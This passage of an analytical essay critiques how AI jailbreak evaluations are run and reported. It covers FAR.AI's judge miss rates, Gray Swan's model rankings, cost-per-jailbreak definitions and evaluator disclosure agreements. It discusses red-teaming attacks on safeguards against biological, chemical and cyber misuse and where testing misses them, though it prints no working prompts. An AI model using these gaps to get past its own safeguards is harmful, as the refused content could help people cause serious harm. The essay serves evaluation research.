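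More importantly, the judge also missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall and 33 percent in biology. If those misses fell at random, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology goals would score 67 percent on average and have about an 8 percent chance of reaching the 75 percent threshold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain.

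Those two models may really be better defended in biology. The judge detected ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3, so it does not miss a third of the responses to every attack. The 33 percent figure also comes from only 60 responses. But the biology result is much weaker evidence of a good defense than the same result in cyber, where the judge missed 11 percent.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that error rates across models show the comparisons still hold. The labels cannot establish this for the strongest models. Labelers read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the models in the headline results. The final labels include no real successes for either model, so the rate of missed jailbreaks cannot be calculated.

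The first round of labels included five successes against GPT-5.5, all of which the judge missed. FAR.AI then had people reread the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labels disagreed, without telling them either verdict, and they reclassified all five as failures. Blind rereading is good practice, but nobody reread the responses on which the judge and labelers agreed, so the second round could only bring the labels closer to the judge. It lowered the overall miss rate from 28.5 to 23.6 percent. FAR.AI publishes both figures, so readers can see the effect of this choice.

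### Ranking 54 models

Gray Swan reports results for 54 models on its benchmark for chemical weapons safeguards. Ranking 54 models involves 54 × 53 ÷ 2 = 1,431 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally safe and someone tested every pair at the 5 percent level, about 72 pairs would be expected to differ significantly by chance. The comparisons are correlated, since a model that scores badly by chance will look worse than many others at once, but this doesn't change the expected number.

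The ranking would also look convincing. Suppose every model has a true failure rate of 3 percent and the tester makes 1,000 independent attempts on each. The lowest measured failure rate would typically be about 1.8 percent and the highest about 4.2 percent, so the last-place model would appear more than twice as easy to break as the leader.

The tracker gives the chance of a break in one attempt as 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows what these differences would mean if each figure came from 1,000 independent attempts. The Bonferroni cut-off for all 1,431 comparisons is 0.000035.

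| Comparison | p-value | Significant alone | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Sol | 0.14 | No | No |
| Sol and Neon | 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| Astra and Neon | 0.0000002 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who cares about only one model, chosen in advance, needs to correct for only 53 comparisons, which puts the cut-off at about 0.0009 and makes the difference between Sol and Neon significant. To tell Astra and Sol apart with 80 percent power, the tester would need about 3,500 attempts per model without a correction and 11,100 with the full correction.

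A leaderboard could show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks. The tester would compare each model with all the others, using tests corrected for multiple comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly safer, and its worst is 54 minus the number that are significantly less safe. A model with five significantly safer models and 30 significantly less safe ones would rank somewhere from 6th to 24th. If all 54 models were equally safe, at least 95 percent of such evaluations would give every model the full range from 1st to 54th, and readers would know not to choose a product by its rank.

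Even a very large test can leave a model's break rate uncertain. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people produced all the breaks, about 133 each on average, and someone who finds a working trick can reuse it, so the messages aren't independent. If they were, and were evenly divided among the models, a model's break rate would have a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. The actual uncertainty depends heavily on how many people took part. Gray Swan could measure it by repeatedly drawing random groups of contestants, keeping each person's messages together, and recalculating the models' ranks.

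### One attempt, a fixed budget or a price

Each ranking also depends on the measure of safety used. The chance of a break in one attempt is easy to compare across models, but it understates the risk from attackers who can retry. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would break Astra (1.4 percent per attempt) about 51 percent of the time and Neon (5.7 percent) about 95 percent of the time. The true figures could be much lower, and the order of two models could reverse, if the breaks are concentrated on a few goals, as in the earlier comparison of SAGE with a classifier.

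Success within a fixed number of attempts is closer to what an attacker experiences, but it assumes every attempt takes the same effort. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that some attacks can take orders of magnitude more computation than others, and proposes measuring an attack by the total number of calculations it requires. That would help when an attacker runs an automated search, but it would leave out the labor of skilled people.

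Researchers can also measure how long experts take to break a model's defenses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The institute still broke every system it tested, which an average time can obscure. Times also depend on who attacks and what they learned from earlier models.

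FAR.AI's main measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A dollar figure is easy to understand, but it depends on the price of using the model. If a developer doubled its prices without changing its defenses, the model would appear twice as secure.

The number also depends on how the tester defines cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost of a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. This figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which counts near-copies of one trick as separate discoveries. The technical report also estimates the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, adjusting for near-copies.

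| Definition of cost | Grok 4.5, cyber domain |
|---|---|
| Figure in the launch post | $24 |
| Attacker who screens candidates cheaply first | $206 |
| Attacker who fully tests every candidate | $954 |

Changing the definition also changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in the launch post, but in the technical report it is the most expensive of the four with a finite cost under both estimates. The order of the models stays the same, as Timm and colleagues emphasize.

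For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI reports a cost of more than $14,200. The technical report says with 95 percent confidence that, if a jailbreak exists, an attacker would need to spend at least that much. This claim is too strong because the figure is a lower bound on an average. If the average cost were exactly $14,200 and attackers tried candidates in random order, about one in ten would succeed by the time they had spent $1,500. The bound is also the same for both kinds of attacker in the table, although one uses 103 prompts per candidate and the other usually uses eight. It therefore seems to be a general cap rather than a separate estimate for each.

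The bound covers only attacks like those in FAR.AI's collection. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would cost too much. Even without adaptation, attacks chosen by one experienced red-teamer did far better than random ones. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor and warns that passing does not certify a model as secure.

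### What guidance asks for

Developers have begun to publish advice on testing, including Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026), which recommends ways to design, run and report tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The basic question is whether the model did the right thing given a particular input, which is narrower than whether a defense is robust.

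Official guidance tends to be general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The template's section on evaluation standards has headings for qualified teams, adequate resources, suitable evaluations and rigorous evaluations (METR, 2025). Sample size and uncertainty presumably belong under rigorous evaluations, but no heading mentions them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 goes a little further. It calls for measures of uncertainty and formal reporting of results, but sets no minimum sample size.

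Other guidance focuses on who does the testing. The UK AI Security Institute values outside evaluators as an independent check on companies' claims, partly because they have no conflict of interest when deciding which risks to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' findings "where appropriate," which largely leaves developers to decide when to use them.

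Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan ranks frontier models and also sells evaluations to the companies that make them. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers those companies findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card." Artificial Analysis chose the harms in its index with help from industry partners, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also develop models. These ties don't show that either ranking is biased, but they make a public method and complete results more important.

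### Who can redact or delay findings

Outside evaluators often need a developer's permission to see internal systems, and the developer may set conditions on what they publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. METR will publish its conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI gives four outside organizations the right to publish independently but keeps the right to redact confidential information and request delays.

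Even a narrow redaction can make a finding impossible to interpret. If a report says that an attack achieved three goals but omits the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether the attacker needed 20 or 20,000. Delaying disclosure can give developers time to fix a flaw before others exploit it, but it can also distort what the public knows when a model launches.

Suppose five evaluators independently test a model and each has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds nothing is about 92 percent. A developer could therefore usually quote a favorable report at launch while the others awaited review, and that report could be entirely accurate. Developers could prevent this by announcing each assessment when it starts, setting a publication date, and agreeing never to redact the numbers of goals, attempts and successes.

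Researchers without a formal agreement face other obstacles. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe reporting channels that differ between companies and nondisclosure agreements that suppress findings. Looking for harmful outputs can also violate a company's usage policy, so some researchers may stay silent. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which would benefit from easier publication but also has direct experience of the problem. If some results are more likely to go unreported than others, published jailbreaks will be an unrepresentative sample.

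### Reasons for secrecy and partial solutions

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it redacts some passages to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defenses. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company. Those readers can hold management to its goals, but none is an outsider with no stake in the result.

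Secrecy can also make a test more accurate. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they do not end up in training data. Developers could still learn the items by recording what evaluators send to their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a commitment by developers not to store or analyze such material without the evaluators' permission. It also reports that Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators access without data retention.

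None of these reasons applies to most items in the first table. An attacker would gain little from knowing the number of goals, the judge's error rates or the number of discarded attacks. FAR.AI published its totals without the working prompts, showed the full report to developers before release, and offers it on request to governments and established security researchers. Attackers can use a result broken down by domain to choose which product to try first, but this risk is smaller if developers have had time to respond.

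Testers can also publish the severity of a jailbreak without its text. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating like the one security researchers use for software flaws. It would grade jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If developers adopted a common scale, readers could compare one company's "critical" jailbreak with another's.

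Procedures are usually safe to disclose as well. Scale Labs explains that the person who chose the prompts for one of its evaluations had not helped write them and had not seen any model's responses. That person could not have picked prompts because a particular model failed on them, and readers can know this without seeing the prompts.

Developers could publish plans in the same way, using a sealed list of goals as in the model plan described earlier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a step in this direction. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters as all participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to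 September.

The original wording is still public, so readers can see that Anthropic did not lower the target afterward. But success meant internal findings that were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. Depending on the results, the company could have judged that by the number of jailbreaks, their severity or how many goals each one achieved. Anthropic could have specified the measure in February without telling attackers anything useful.
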